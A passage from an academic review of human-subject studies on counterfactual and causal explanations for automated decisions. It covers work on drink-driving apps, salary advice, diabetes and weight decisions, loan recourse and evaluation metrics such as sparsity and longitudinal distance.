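The counterfactual group guessed reliably better than the control group, though by less than five percentage points. The causal group didn't differ reliably from either. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, but the counterfactual group didn't differ reliably on either measure from people who got no explanation. So part of the apparent preference for counterfactuals may be a dislike of being told that John is over the limit because he drank 4 units, when the 4 units were already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been fine.

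Warren and colleagues also found that people guessed more accurately about categorical features, such as gender or a full stomach, than about continuous ones, such as weight. Accuracy improved between the two halves of the test for categorical features but stayed about the same for continuous ones. This happened whatever explanation people saw, so it shows that some features are easier to learn about, not that counterfactuals work better for them. The number of possible values may explain the difference, since gender had two values in these cases and drinking time had 60. Most of Tom's features were also yes-or-no, so it is unclear whether an explanation about £2,000 more in savings would affect people's beliefs as much as one about a plant.

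Celar and Byrne followed this up with four experiments. (They report 731 participants in total, but the four samples add up to 720.) Besides the alcohol app, they used an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Its cases were the same except for their technical labels, so a full or empty stomach became one of two chemical ratings. Participants saw 16 cases with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases without help.

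In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate or confident with counterfactuals. Familiarity with the topic mattered more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people were right 66% of the time about alcohol, the familiar topic, and 56% of the time about chemicals.

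In the second, 173 people imagined that the details described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The counterfactual group did slightly better overall, even though their preference for counterfactuals was no longer statistically reliable. Celar and Byrne see this as some reassurance that the explanations people prefer can also be the useful ones.

Compared with the causal group, the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate when driving or handling the chemical was safe, but about 8 points less accurate when it wasn't. Since the right answer in the unsafe cases was to refuse, the counterfactual group was more willing to go ahead in both cases. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help most when they mention the bad outcome. But much of the difference could also be a general shift towards saying yes, which would be dangerous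 in a drink-driving app. The experiment also excluded 49 people with strong views against ever driving after a drink or handling such chemicals, so the participants were probably less cautious than the public.

The last two experiments reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less, for example, put someone over the limit. People noticed this with alcohol. They rated the explanations as unhelpful and agreed with the app in only 42% or 43% of the new cases. People judging chemicals had no knowledge to rely on. They agreed with the app 52% or 53% of the time and rated the wrong explanations as more helpful than people judging alcohol did. The wording made no reliable difference.

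Participants became more willing to recommend an office plant even though they knew a fair amount about salaries. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar domains, where people have less reason to doubt a suggested cause. Celar and Byrne's results fit that expectation but don't test it, because Celar and Byrne measured judgements about the app and about safety, not beliefs about causes.

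### Later evidence and remaining gaps

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the salary experiments yet, and most later studies concern other effects of explanations. The closest is *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. In five of them, participants faced a risky choice in which an AI proposed the option people don't usually take, and they switched to it when they received a counterfactual explanation. This supports the idea that counterfactuals make people more willing to act, though not necessarily by changing their beliefs about causes. In two other experiments, counterfactuals and statements about how things could turn out differently in future were equally good for understanding and satisfaction. So telling Tom what could happen if he buys a plant may be no safer than telling him what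 would have happened if he had owned one.

The evidence on understanding and trust is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for ordinary counterfactual explanations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's comprehension without reliably making them more confident. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study of 200 people by Xuan, Small and colleagues, found that counterfactuals were harder to understand than feature importance scores but less likely to lead people to conclusions that the explanation didn't support. A lender that replaced its counterfactuals with such scores to avoid the office plant problem might therefore cause more people to misread its explanations.

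Some researchers now want to use AI models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) checks such models against a fixed human ranking, with counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and no explanation last. Accuracy in the alcohol study followed the same order, but the causal group didn't differ reliably from either of the others, and it came last for satisfaction and trust. A model could therefore match the fixed ranking and still predict people's reactions poorly.

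The salary experiments also did not test how people behave when the decision is their own. Participants advised an imaginary friend who was assumed to have whatever time and money the advice required. An applicant who has to spend their own money might think harder about whether a feature affects the outcome, or might be desperate enough to try anything. About three quarters of the participants were women, and all came from the UK or Ireland. Each explanation mentioned only one feature, while real ones often list several. Tešić and Hahn suspect that longer explanations would take more effort to read and change causal beliefs less, because people tend to find simple explanations more convincing.

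## Weight, diabetes and money: when causal information improves decisions

The people who recommended an office plant had apparently picked up a false idea of what raises pay. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether correct causal information helps people choose well, using everyday questions about weight, diabetes and retirement savings. The information helped with one question but often made people's choices worse.

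### Why causal knowledge should help

An employee who sees a colleague in expensive clothes can guess that the colleague earns a lot, but learns nothing new about their own salary from buying such clothes, because they already know why they have them. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) argue that a choice is an intervention, and that an event someone brings about by intervening is not evidence of its normal causes. They suggest that people deliberate by imagining an intervention in a simplified causal model and working out what would follow. This is much like computing a structural counterfactual, but less precise.

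Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) reported four experiments. In two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated their own choices much as they treated interventions.

Causal knowledge can also help people choose which information to check. In experiments on prediction, people who knew that some cues were causally connected to the outcome checked those cues first and relied on them. When they could also learn how reliable each cue was, they checked fewer cues and made more accurate decisions than people without the causal information.

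But people can only reason from the causal model they have, which may be wrong. Much of the earlier research also used invented machines or diseases, where participants knew only what the experimenter told them. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people already have beliefs about the topic.

### What counted as a good decision

In Zheng and colleagues' first experiment, participants advised Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight without giving up her social life or studies. They could suggest walking for 30 minutes every weekend, eating a healthy diet, avoiding her friends, or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of a healthy weight. The walk fell short of the recommended amount of exercise, and avoiding friends would affect her weight only indirectly.

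In the later questions about health and money, the correct answer acted on more causes than the other answers, or on a stronger cause. A good decision in these experiments is therefore the option that, according to the causal model, should do most for the stated goal. Whether a decision is good in this sense doesn't depend on how it turns out or how confident the person is. Jane could follow the best advice and still gain weight, just as the student who resits the exam has good reason to attend office hours but may still fail, and people can be sure of a bad choice.

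The definition leaves out whether Jane would stick to the advice. Someone who thinks students keep up weekly walks but abandon diets has a reason to choose the "wrong" answer. This matters less for comparing groups, because Zheng and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so such opinions should be about equally common in each.

The more direct cause isn't always the better one to act on, either. In one of their artificial questions, an alien called Vop can pass a thought to Ker, who can pass it to Ogg, and each step works 90% of the time. A thought planted in Ker's mind has a 90% chance of reaching Ogg, against 81% for one planted in Vop's, so the direct cause is better. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) gives an example where the indirect cause is better. If a deformed gasket lets oil into a car's coolant, flushing the cooling system removes the oil directly, but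 the oil comes back until someone replaces the gasket. The better choice depends on how reliable each causal step is and how long the solution has to last.

### Four experiments

Zheng and colleagues recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw correct causal information, as text or as a diagram with arrows. The table gives the share of correct answers.

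| Experiment and question | Participants | Question only | With text | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jane's weight | 1,718 | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| 2. Bob's diabetes | 559 without diabetes | 69.9% | – | 86.6% |
| | 23 with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | – | 50.0% |
| 3. Jane's weight | 567 | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 3. Bob's diabetes | 320 without diabetes | 66.9% | – | 86.6% |
| 4. Alan's diabetes risk | 503 without diabetes | 68.9% | 56.8% | 74.7% |
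| | 19 with type 2 diabetes | 100% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Both kinds of information made advice about Jane's weight worse. The diagram lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, mostly because more people recommended the weekend walk. It correctly showed exercise as a cause of a healthy weight, so it may have drawn attention to an option that would have little effect. Participants who said the diagram had helped them did no better than the few who said it hadn't affected their answer.

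The second experiment was about type 2 diabetes, which fewer people know from experience. Bob has the disease, wants to avoid insulin injections and is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The correct advice was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, which covers both diet and exercise. The diagram clearly helped people without diabetes, a group that here includes carers of people with diabetes. Among people with diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = .69).

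The third experiment repeated both questions and asked people how confident they were. With the diagram, the share who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% for Jane's weight but rose from 41.7% to 68.8% for Bob's diabetes. Accuracy moved in the same direction. But even people who were very confident about Jane's weight were right less often with the diagram (81.8%) than without information (91.5%). Too few people with diabetes took part to compare them with novices, so this experiment only compares a familiar topic with an unfamiliar one.

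In the fourth experiment, people advised Alan, who wants to lower his risk of diabetes, and James, who wants less risk in his savings as he approaches retirement. The correct advice for James was to sell some of his shares and keep the money in a savings account. Causal information reduced the proportion of correct answers about James from 70.3% to 58.0%, with text and diagram combined.

Causal information made no reliable difference to how people without diabetes answered the question about Alan. All seven people with type 2 diabetes who saw only the question answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 12 who also got causal information (p = .017). This is the only statistically reliable drop among people with diabetes. Zheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the two experiments that examined people with diabetes included only 42 of them in total. The harm to experienced patients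 is therefore much less certain than the harm to people answering questions about weight.

The benefit to novices was also narrow, since both reliable gains came from the question about Bob. In Alan's case, people without diabetes did somewhat better with the diagram and worse with the text.

### Familiarity or knowledge?

An inability to read causal diagrams doesn't fully explain people's difficulty. The fourth experiment included three artificial questions, about switches on a conveyor belt, robots that respond to coloured lights, and the thought-sharing aliens. With causal information, people got about 80% of these right, compared with 57.5% (text) and 65.2% (diagram) of the questions about Alan and James.

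The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the real-world questions were both more familiar and harder to connect with the diagram. On the conveyor belt, the possible answers were the same switches shown in the diagram. For James, people had to work out that moving money from shares to a savings account would lower the "volatility" of his portfolio and make it more diverse.

Zheng and colleagues also measured what people knew separately from what they thought they knew. Participants rated their knowledge of diabetes and finance relative to other people their age and took a short test on each subject. Ratings and test scores were barely correlated (−0.09 for diabetes and 0.07 for finance), and the finance correlation was not reliably different from zero. People with experience of retirement plans or diabetes rated their knowledge higher, but those with diabetes scored slightly lower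 on the diabetes test.

For James, causal information lowered accuracy regardless of people's experience, and the effect didn't reliably depend on their test scores or self-ratings. These results don't support the researchers' prediction that the information would hurt people who believed they already knew a lot. People who said they knew less than others fell from 80.6% correct to 51.6% with the diagram, while those who said they knew more fell only from 66.7% to 62.2%.

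Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a topic may matter more than knowledge of it. Most people have heard plenty about diets and savings, whether or not they manage either well, and may find it hard to fit a new diagram to what they already believe. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure familiarity directly. Experienced people spent about as long on the questions as others did, so it is less likely that they simply ignored the diagrams.

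### Finding the gaps first

If people misjudge what they know, showing them the gaps might make them more receptive. Kleinberg and Marsh tested this in *Tell me something I don't know* (2020), using five questions on preventing and managing diabetes. In their first experiment, 263 people with and without type 2 diabetes either explained step by step how the disease develops and how people manage it, or listed its characteristics. Writing the explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding from 4.63 to 4.24 on a seven-point scale.

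The second experiment replaced the explanation with a 24-question quiz. Some of the 250 participants, none of whom had diabetes, took the quiz and others skipped it. The table shows the share of correct decisions by people without diabetes.

| Before the decisions | No diagram | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Listed characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Explained the causes | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| No quiz | 72.1% | 58.6% |
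| Quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Both exercises removed the harm the diagrams caused, but neither made the diagrams more helpful than no information. Telling people their quiz scores made no difference, and people with higher scores didn't make better decisions. The explanation exercise had no reliable effect on people with diabetes.

It isn't clear why the exercises worked. People may have used the diagram to fill the gaps they had noticed, or they may have decided to rely on their own judgement. The timings give some support to the second explanation. Without a quiz, people took reliably longer when they had a diagram, but after the quiz they didn't.

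Kleinberg and Marsh say that the diagrams' harmful effect replicates the earlier study. But in that study, people without diabetes had benefited from the diagram about Bob, so the new result contradicts it in one respect. Lack of experience therefore can't be enough to make a diagram useful. The results may differ because Bob's diagram accompanied a single question, whose answer combined two of the causes, while the newer diagrams each had six factors and were each used for two or three questions.

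### Showing only the relevant causes

The same two researchers tested that possibility in 2023. They made full diagrams of topics such as body weight, buying a house and giving to charity, then extracted the part that led to the correct answer. In one experiment, they instead kept the full diagram and coloured that part orange.

| Topics and participants | No diagram | Full diagram | Relevant part shown alone or highlighted |
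|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight (263 people) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% (alone) |
| Twelve everyday topics (300) | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% (alone) |
| The same twelve topics (300) | 65.8% | 65.1% | 81.1% (highlighted) |

Causal information can thus help with familiar topics. Highlighting didn't change which causes the diagram showed, so people seem to have trouble telling which part of the full diagram applies to the decision, in addition to any difficulty reconciling it with their beliefs.

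A little irrelevant information is enough to cause this problem. In another experiment, with 400 people, adding two factors and their arrows to the small diagrams reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 63.3%, which was not reliably better than accuracy without a diagram.

The small diagrams came close to giving away the correct answer, because the researchers used that answer to select the relevant part. Müller makes a related criticism of this whole line of research, arguing that participants mainly had to find the part of the diagram that matched an option, and that the other options were often implausible. For example, one question about losing weight offered fast-forwarding through television commercials as an option.

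Müller instead asked people to judge treatments for problems with horses' hooves, an unfamiliar subject. Most of the treatments would help to some extent. Detailed diagrams of the causal mechanisms made participants slightly less sceptical of treatments that dealt with root causes, but participants still preferred treatments that only fixed the symptoms. So even when people have few beliefs of their own about a subject, a good explanation of the causes may not change their choices much.

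Actual knowledge may still help. In *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025) found that people who knew more about managing diabetes made more accurate decisions, while those who thought they knew more made less accurate ones. Simpler diagrams helped regardless of what people already knew.

### What people add to the information

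Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to explain their choices, because multiple-choice answers don't reveal why people ignored or misread a diagram. Each person answered four questions on weight, retirement savings and diabetes. Each question came with no information, a text or a diagram, assigned at random. People were right 61.6% of the time without information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

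People considered many things that were not in the question, including side effects, their own preferences and how hard an action would be. One thought a healthy diet was the hardest option because it takes effort every day, while another thought it was among the easiest. Someone else chose exercise because they felt doctors prescribe too much medication. These considerations are often sensible, but the researchers left them out of their definition of a correct answer.

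Without causal information, people who drew on prior knowledge, personal experience or how easy an action seemed were more likely to be right. With a diagram, none of these predicted accuracy. Participants also described how the information compared with their own beliefs. With text, those who reported a partial match were less likely to be right, while those who reported no match were more likely. With a diagram, the only reliable predictor was relying on the information alone.

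Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that partial agreement is particularly difficult because people have to reconcile two overlapping accounts. If the accounts have nothing in common, people can use one and ignore the other. This explanation is tentative. The researchers developed their categories from the same answers they analysed, and they didn't test whether people's beliefs were true. People also compared the information with their beliefs only after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

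### When correct advice conflicts with a belief

None of these experiments tested algorithmic recourse, so any lesson for it is an inference. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that methods that can't separate correlation from causation may give decision-makers poor or even wrong explanations. They want explanations to have "causability", meaning how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding in a particular setting. By that standard, the causal model must be correct and the person must also understand and use it.

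For example, the causal advice for the applicant with \$75,000 in salary and \$25,000 in savings is to reach a salary of \$85,000, because the higher salary will also raise their savings to \$28,000. An applicant who knows the lender's formula but assumes that their savings will stay the same would calculate 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000 points. This is less than the 225,000 they need, so they might reject correct advice as a mistake.

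The advice partly matches what the applicant believes. They agree that a raise would help but not that it would increase their savings. The 2023 results suggest that the lender should explain that one link and leave out the rest of its causal graph. It could write, "We expect you to save about \$3,000 of the extra \$10,000, and we have counted that towards your total." This letter has a simpler purpose than the diagrams did, because the applicant doesn't have to pick the best action from a list.

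Applicants sometimes know better than the lender how much of a raise they would save. If this applicant would save only 10%, each extra dollar of salary adds 1.5 points instead of 2.5, so a raise of \$10,000 brings them to 215,000 points and the lender refuses again. They would need a raise of about \$16,700. The researchers in the experiments could treat the causal information as correct and a conflicting answer as an error, but a lender can't, because its equation describes only what applicants usually do. The lender should therefore ask applicants how much of a raise they expect to save before it calculates the advice.

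## Mushrooms, obesity and heart disease: do computed scores match human judgement?

Asking applicants what they know takes time, and researchers who develop counterfactual methods seldom do it. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) cite a review of 100 studies of such methods, of which 21 tested explanations on people and only 7 used people to compare methods. Most comparisons rely on computed scores, such as the number of changed features or the distance to real records. These scores are easy to calculate and repeatable, but they measure quality only if they are related to what people find believable or helpful.

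### Seven scores and 85 explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven common scores with the judgements of 167 people. They used three public datasets and trained a model on each. The first model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous from features such as its smell and the colour of its cap. Another sorts people into seven weight categories using their eating habits and physical condition, and the last predicts heart disease from clinical measurements. A standard method then looked for counterfactuals near typical members of the desired class, and found one for a little under half of the cases. Liedeker and colleagues selected 30 counterfactuals about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and all 25 about heart disease, and calculated these scores for each:

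- Sparsity is the number of features that change.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes.
- Closeness is the average distance to the five nearest records in the training data.
- Diversity is high if the changed features reveal little about one another.
- The oracle score is high if both the original model and a second, independently trained one are confident that the new profile belongs to the desired class.
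- The trust score is high if the new profile is much nearer to records of its predicted class than to records of any other class.
- Completeness is high if the counterfactual changes the features that matter most to the model's prediction.

For sparsity, proximity and closeness, a lower number is supposed to be better.

None of the seven scores uses a causal model, so the study doesn't test whether people notice causal inconsistency. Sparsity and proximity can even give better scores to causally inconsistent counterfactuals. For a 41-year-old without a master's degree, a counterfactual that adds the degree but leaves the age at 41 changes one feature, while one that also raises the age to 44 changes two. The first is impossible because earning the degree takes time, but it scores better on both measures.

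Each participant saw 12 explanations, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so low ratings mean approval. The average was 2.10, which is slightly approving. Participants' answers to the five questions were so similar that Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a combined rating.

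### Weak and inconsistent correlations

The table shows the clearest correlations between scores and ratings.

| Data | Explanations | Scores with clear correlations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | – |
| All three | 85 | Trust score | 0.31 |

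Across all 85 explanations, the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the combined rating. Every other score has a correlation with that rating between -0.1 and 0.1.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity, but they may have this the wrong way round. Their reading would be correct if they had reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations, but they don't mention doing so, and their averages suggest that they didn't. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87. On a reversed scale it would be the worst-rated quality, which is unlikely for a short table with highlighted changes. On the original scale, where lower ratings are better, the negative correlations mean that people liked mushroom explanations better when more features changed, and the positive correlation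 for the trust score means that explanations with high trust scores were slightly less popular.

The main finding holds either way. Diversity correlates negatively with human judgement for mushrooms and positively for obesity, whereas a general measure of quality should at least correlate in the same direction everywhere.

It is harder to conclude that the scores are uninformative. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5, and would often miss smaller ones. Even a measured correlation of zero in the heart data would be compatible with a true value as large as 0.4. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score worth using in place of people would show a large effect. That is fair, but a score with a weaker correlation could still help to filter out bad explanations.

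The combined rating also varied little across explanations, with a standard deviation of only 0.22, and participants often disagreed with each other, so there was little consistent variation for the scores to predict. On the other hand, the three datasets involve 126 correlations, so about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Researchers often report several scores side by side, hoping they complement each other. Liedeker and colleagues therefore tried to predict people's ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven scores, using five kinds of model. They measured success with $R^2$ on explanations the model hadn't seen. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse. The mean was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random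 forest reached 0.33 using three scores, and adding more made the predictions worse.

The small sample explains part of this failure. Each model for the heart data learned from about 20 explanations, far too few to work out how seven scores combine. With so few examples, adding scores could make predictions worse even if each score contained some useful information. The 0.33 is also the best of 127 attempts, so it is probably too optimistic.

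### Feasible, and likely to work

Domnich and colleagues had a better chance of finding differences because they deliberately varied their explanations. They took the output of counterfactual methods on data such as the Adult census records and modified some of it, producing 30 scenarios that ranged from sensible to absurd. They recruited 206 people to rate every scenario for satisfaction and seven other qualities, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is best. They later excluded ten participants, based on warning signs such as rating a change of birthplace as feasible. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 across the scenarios.

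In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, most of the same researchers examined which qualities predict satisfaction. The table shows how much satisfaction rises when one rating goes up by a point and the other ratings in the regression stay the same.

| Rating | All seven ratings | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
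| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Variation in satisfaction explained | 76% | 58% |

Trust here means believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. People were therefore most satisfied with advice that they thought someone could follow and that they expected to work. Expecting advice to work is a belief about causes, and it can be wrong. For example, the people who recommended an office plant to Tom might well have rated that advice highly for trust.

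Consistency, which the researchers also call coherence, means that the parts of an explanation don't contradict each other. In some scenarios they changed connected features, such as hours of study and average grade, either together or in conflict. This is the closest these rating studies come to testing causal consistency. Consistency has a small coefficient when the regression includes feasibility and trust and a much larger one when it doesn't, possibly because people who notice a contradiction also doubt that the advice is feasible or would work, so the effect of consistency shows up in those ratings.

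The regression can't confirm this, because each person gave all the ratings for a scenario together and their overall impression probably influenced every answer. That also helps explain why these ratings, which already contain human judgement, predict satisfaction so much better than computed scores do.

Domnich and colleagues also used language models to predict the ratings. Without special training, the models predicted up to 63% of the ratings correctly. After training on the ratings, they reached 85% when choosing between three levels. This could make large comparisons affordable, but a model that imitates human ratings will also reproduce people's mistakes about causes.

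### Which advice people would follow

People can be satisfied with an explanation and still not act on it. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) studied 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their details for an imaginary application. Two weeks later, each received a rejection and five plans for getting approved, based on the profiles of people with higher incomes. They rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

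Neither the number of changes nor their total size was clearly related to how reasonable people found the explanation. People were most willing to act when the changes were smallest, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Distance can therefore separate easy plans from hard ones, but it poorly predicts which of two hard plans people would rather follow.

Some participants found small changes too trivial to explain a refusal. One plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of less than two, and the participant commented, "Almost same". They were right to be sceptical, because the hidden lending rule only compared the loan with the applicant's income, so more teleworking wouldn't have helped unless it raised their income. Another participant's plan included rising from ordinary employee to company president, and they fully accepted it as an explanation.

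Distance may also fail because people find different things difficult. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, interviewed 41 people twice about imaginary loan refusals. In the first session, each person chose between two ways of getting approved in 25 cases. The researchers used these choices to estimate a personal weight $w_i$ for each feature, and then measured distance as

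$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the feature's range, as in the cost formula for the savings example. A large weight means that the person finds the feature hard to change. In the second session, one option had the smaller weighted distance and the other had the smaller ordinary distance. People chose the option with the smaller weighted distance 80.2% of the time. In a pilot with 20 other people, the researchers had used the same weights for everyone, and participants chose the option those weights favoured only 36% of the time.

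People also had limits on how much they could change. One participant couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% because they would have to change jobs. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage model in which people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the model on the same interviews they had used to develop it, so it still needs testing on new people.

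They had also generated income, credit score, education, employment and loan amount independently, so there were no causal links between the artificial applicants' features. Participants assumed some links anyway, such as one between a large raise and a new job.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, also found that learning costs from paired comparisons worked best, but only when language models supplied extra judgements in place of people.

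### What the alien game can and can't show

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured how well people learned from counterfactuals instead of which ones they preferred. Their result counts against the assumption that counterfactuals near the data are more helpful. In their online game, players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, without knowing which plants were nutritious. The pack grew or shrank in each of 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw only combinations from the training data, a common way to keep counterfactuals plausible.

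Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the second group to learn more. The groups gave similar answers about how useful and understandable the explanations were, and identified the relevant plants about equally well. The evidence is modest, since the overall effect was small and only 74 of the 100 players passed the checks for attention and data quality.

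The lack of familiar causes could explain the result. A loan applicant who reads about a higher salary and larger savings can remember the two changes as a raise and its usual consequence. A new player of the alien game has no such knowledge, so they have to remember a suggestion that changes four plants as four separate things. It is much easier to work out which change mattered if only one plant changes. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that larger changes may have demanded more mental effort, and that small changes may have felt more plausible to newcomers or motivated them by showing how narrowly they had missed a better result.

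The way the researchers created the data may matter even more. They generated every possible combination of plants equally often, then trained the model on a sample that could contain at most a third of them. Combinations were missing only because of this sampling, not because they were implausible, so restricting suggestions to the sample made them less similar to the player's choice without making them more realistic.

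The result also doesn't count against causal consistency. As Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge, players could make any change and the features were independent, so the closest counterfactual was already causally consistent. Comparing closest and causal counterfactuals would require a game in which the plants affect each other.

### Comparing advice with changes people have made

Closeness to the data depends only on the profile a person would end up with. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, look at the change itself, using longitudinal data, which record the same people at different times. Let $D_i$ be the change in person $i$'s features between two records. If $x$ is someone's current profile and $e$ is the counterfactual, the recommended change is $e-x$. The measure finds the $s$ recorded changes most similar to it and averages their distances from it:

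$$L(x,e)=\min_{|I|=s}\;\frac1s\sum_{i\in I}\bigl\lVert(e-x)-D_i\bigr\rVert$$

Here $I$ is the set of people whose changes are averaged. A low value means that several people have changed in a similar way. Averaging over several people prevents one unusual case from making a change look normal.

Suppose a bank's records contain two changes. One customer's salary rose by \$10,000 and their savings by \$3,000, and another's salary rose by \$5,000 and their savings by \$1,500. With $s=1$ and distances in plain dollars, advice to earn \$10,000 more and save \$3,000 more has a distance of zero. Advice to earn \$25,000 more without saving more has a distance of 15,000 + 3,000 = 18,000, even if many customers already have that salary and balance.

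Density can't make this distinction. Asemota and Hooker's measure can also penalise changing profession while gaining tenure in the current job, or gaining a degree without getting older, without needing a hand-written causal rule. In practice, they scale each feature by how much it changes over time, whereas the 2017 distance scaled it by how much it varies between people. These two quantities can differ greatly, as with birthplace, which varies a lot between people but never changes for any one person.

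The researchers first tried the measure on hospital records with 1,350 features, taken at admission and again four hours later. A model predicted acute respiratory failure, and DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients with that prediction. When DiCE could change any feature, 74% of the counterfactuals changed something that hadn't changed for any patient in the comparison data. About half changed a feature the researchers treat as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients had any counterfactual that passed the plausibility test. When DiCE could change only vital signs, every counterfactual passed, but it found counterfactuals for only 120 patients.

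A second test used census data on income. The data had no repeat records for the same people, so Asemota and Hooker simulated changes over time. In the simulation, people aged by one to ten years, and some gained education or swapped careers with someone of similar education. The table compares an ordinary search with one that also minimises the longitudinal distance, for two income thresholds.

| | Ordinary, \$30,000 | Longitudinal, \$30,000 | Ordinary, \$50,000 | Longitudinal, \$50,000 |
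|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that changed an "immutable" feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros are largely due to the simulation, which never changed race, nationality or marital status, although marital status can change in real life. The loss of valid answers is more informative. The longitudinal search found no valid counterfactual for a 33-year-old black woman, while the ordinary search changed her into a white husband in one answer and a wife from Scotland in another. Asemota and Hooker attribute the difficulty largely to the model's use of income differences by race and gender.

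The measure also discourages unusual changes but does not rule them out. It allowed advice that a 37-year-old man get a vocational degree and become 53, although nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years.

Even a common change may not have the effect that the advice assumes. Like the methods that learn which features move together, the measure doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so it would give a distance of zero to a plan to deposit \$3,000 and expect a \$10,000 raise to follow. In the hospital, vital signs may improve because a patient is recovering, so a drug that lowers the heart rate might do nothing for the patient's lungs.

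Asemota and Hooker also point out that the records don't show which changes people made on purpose, and that people might change differently once they receive recommendations. As with office hours, a randomised trial would give a better estimate of an action's average effect.
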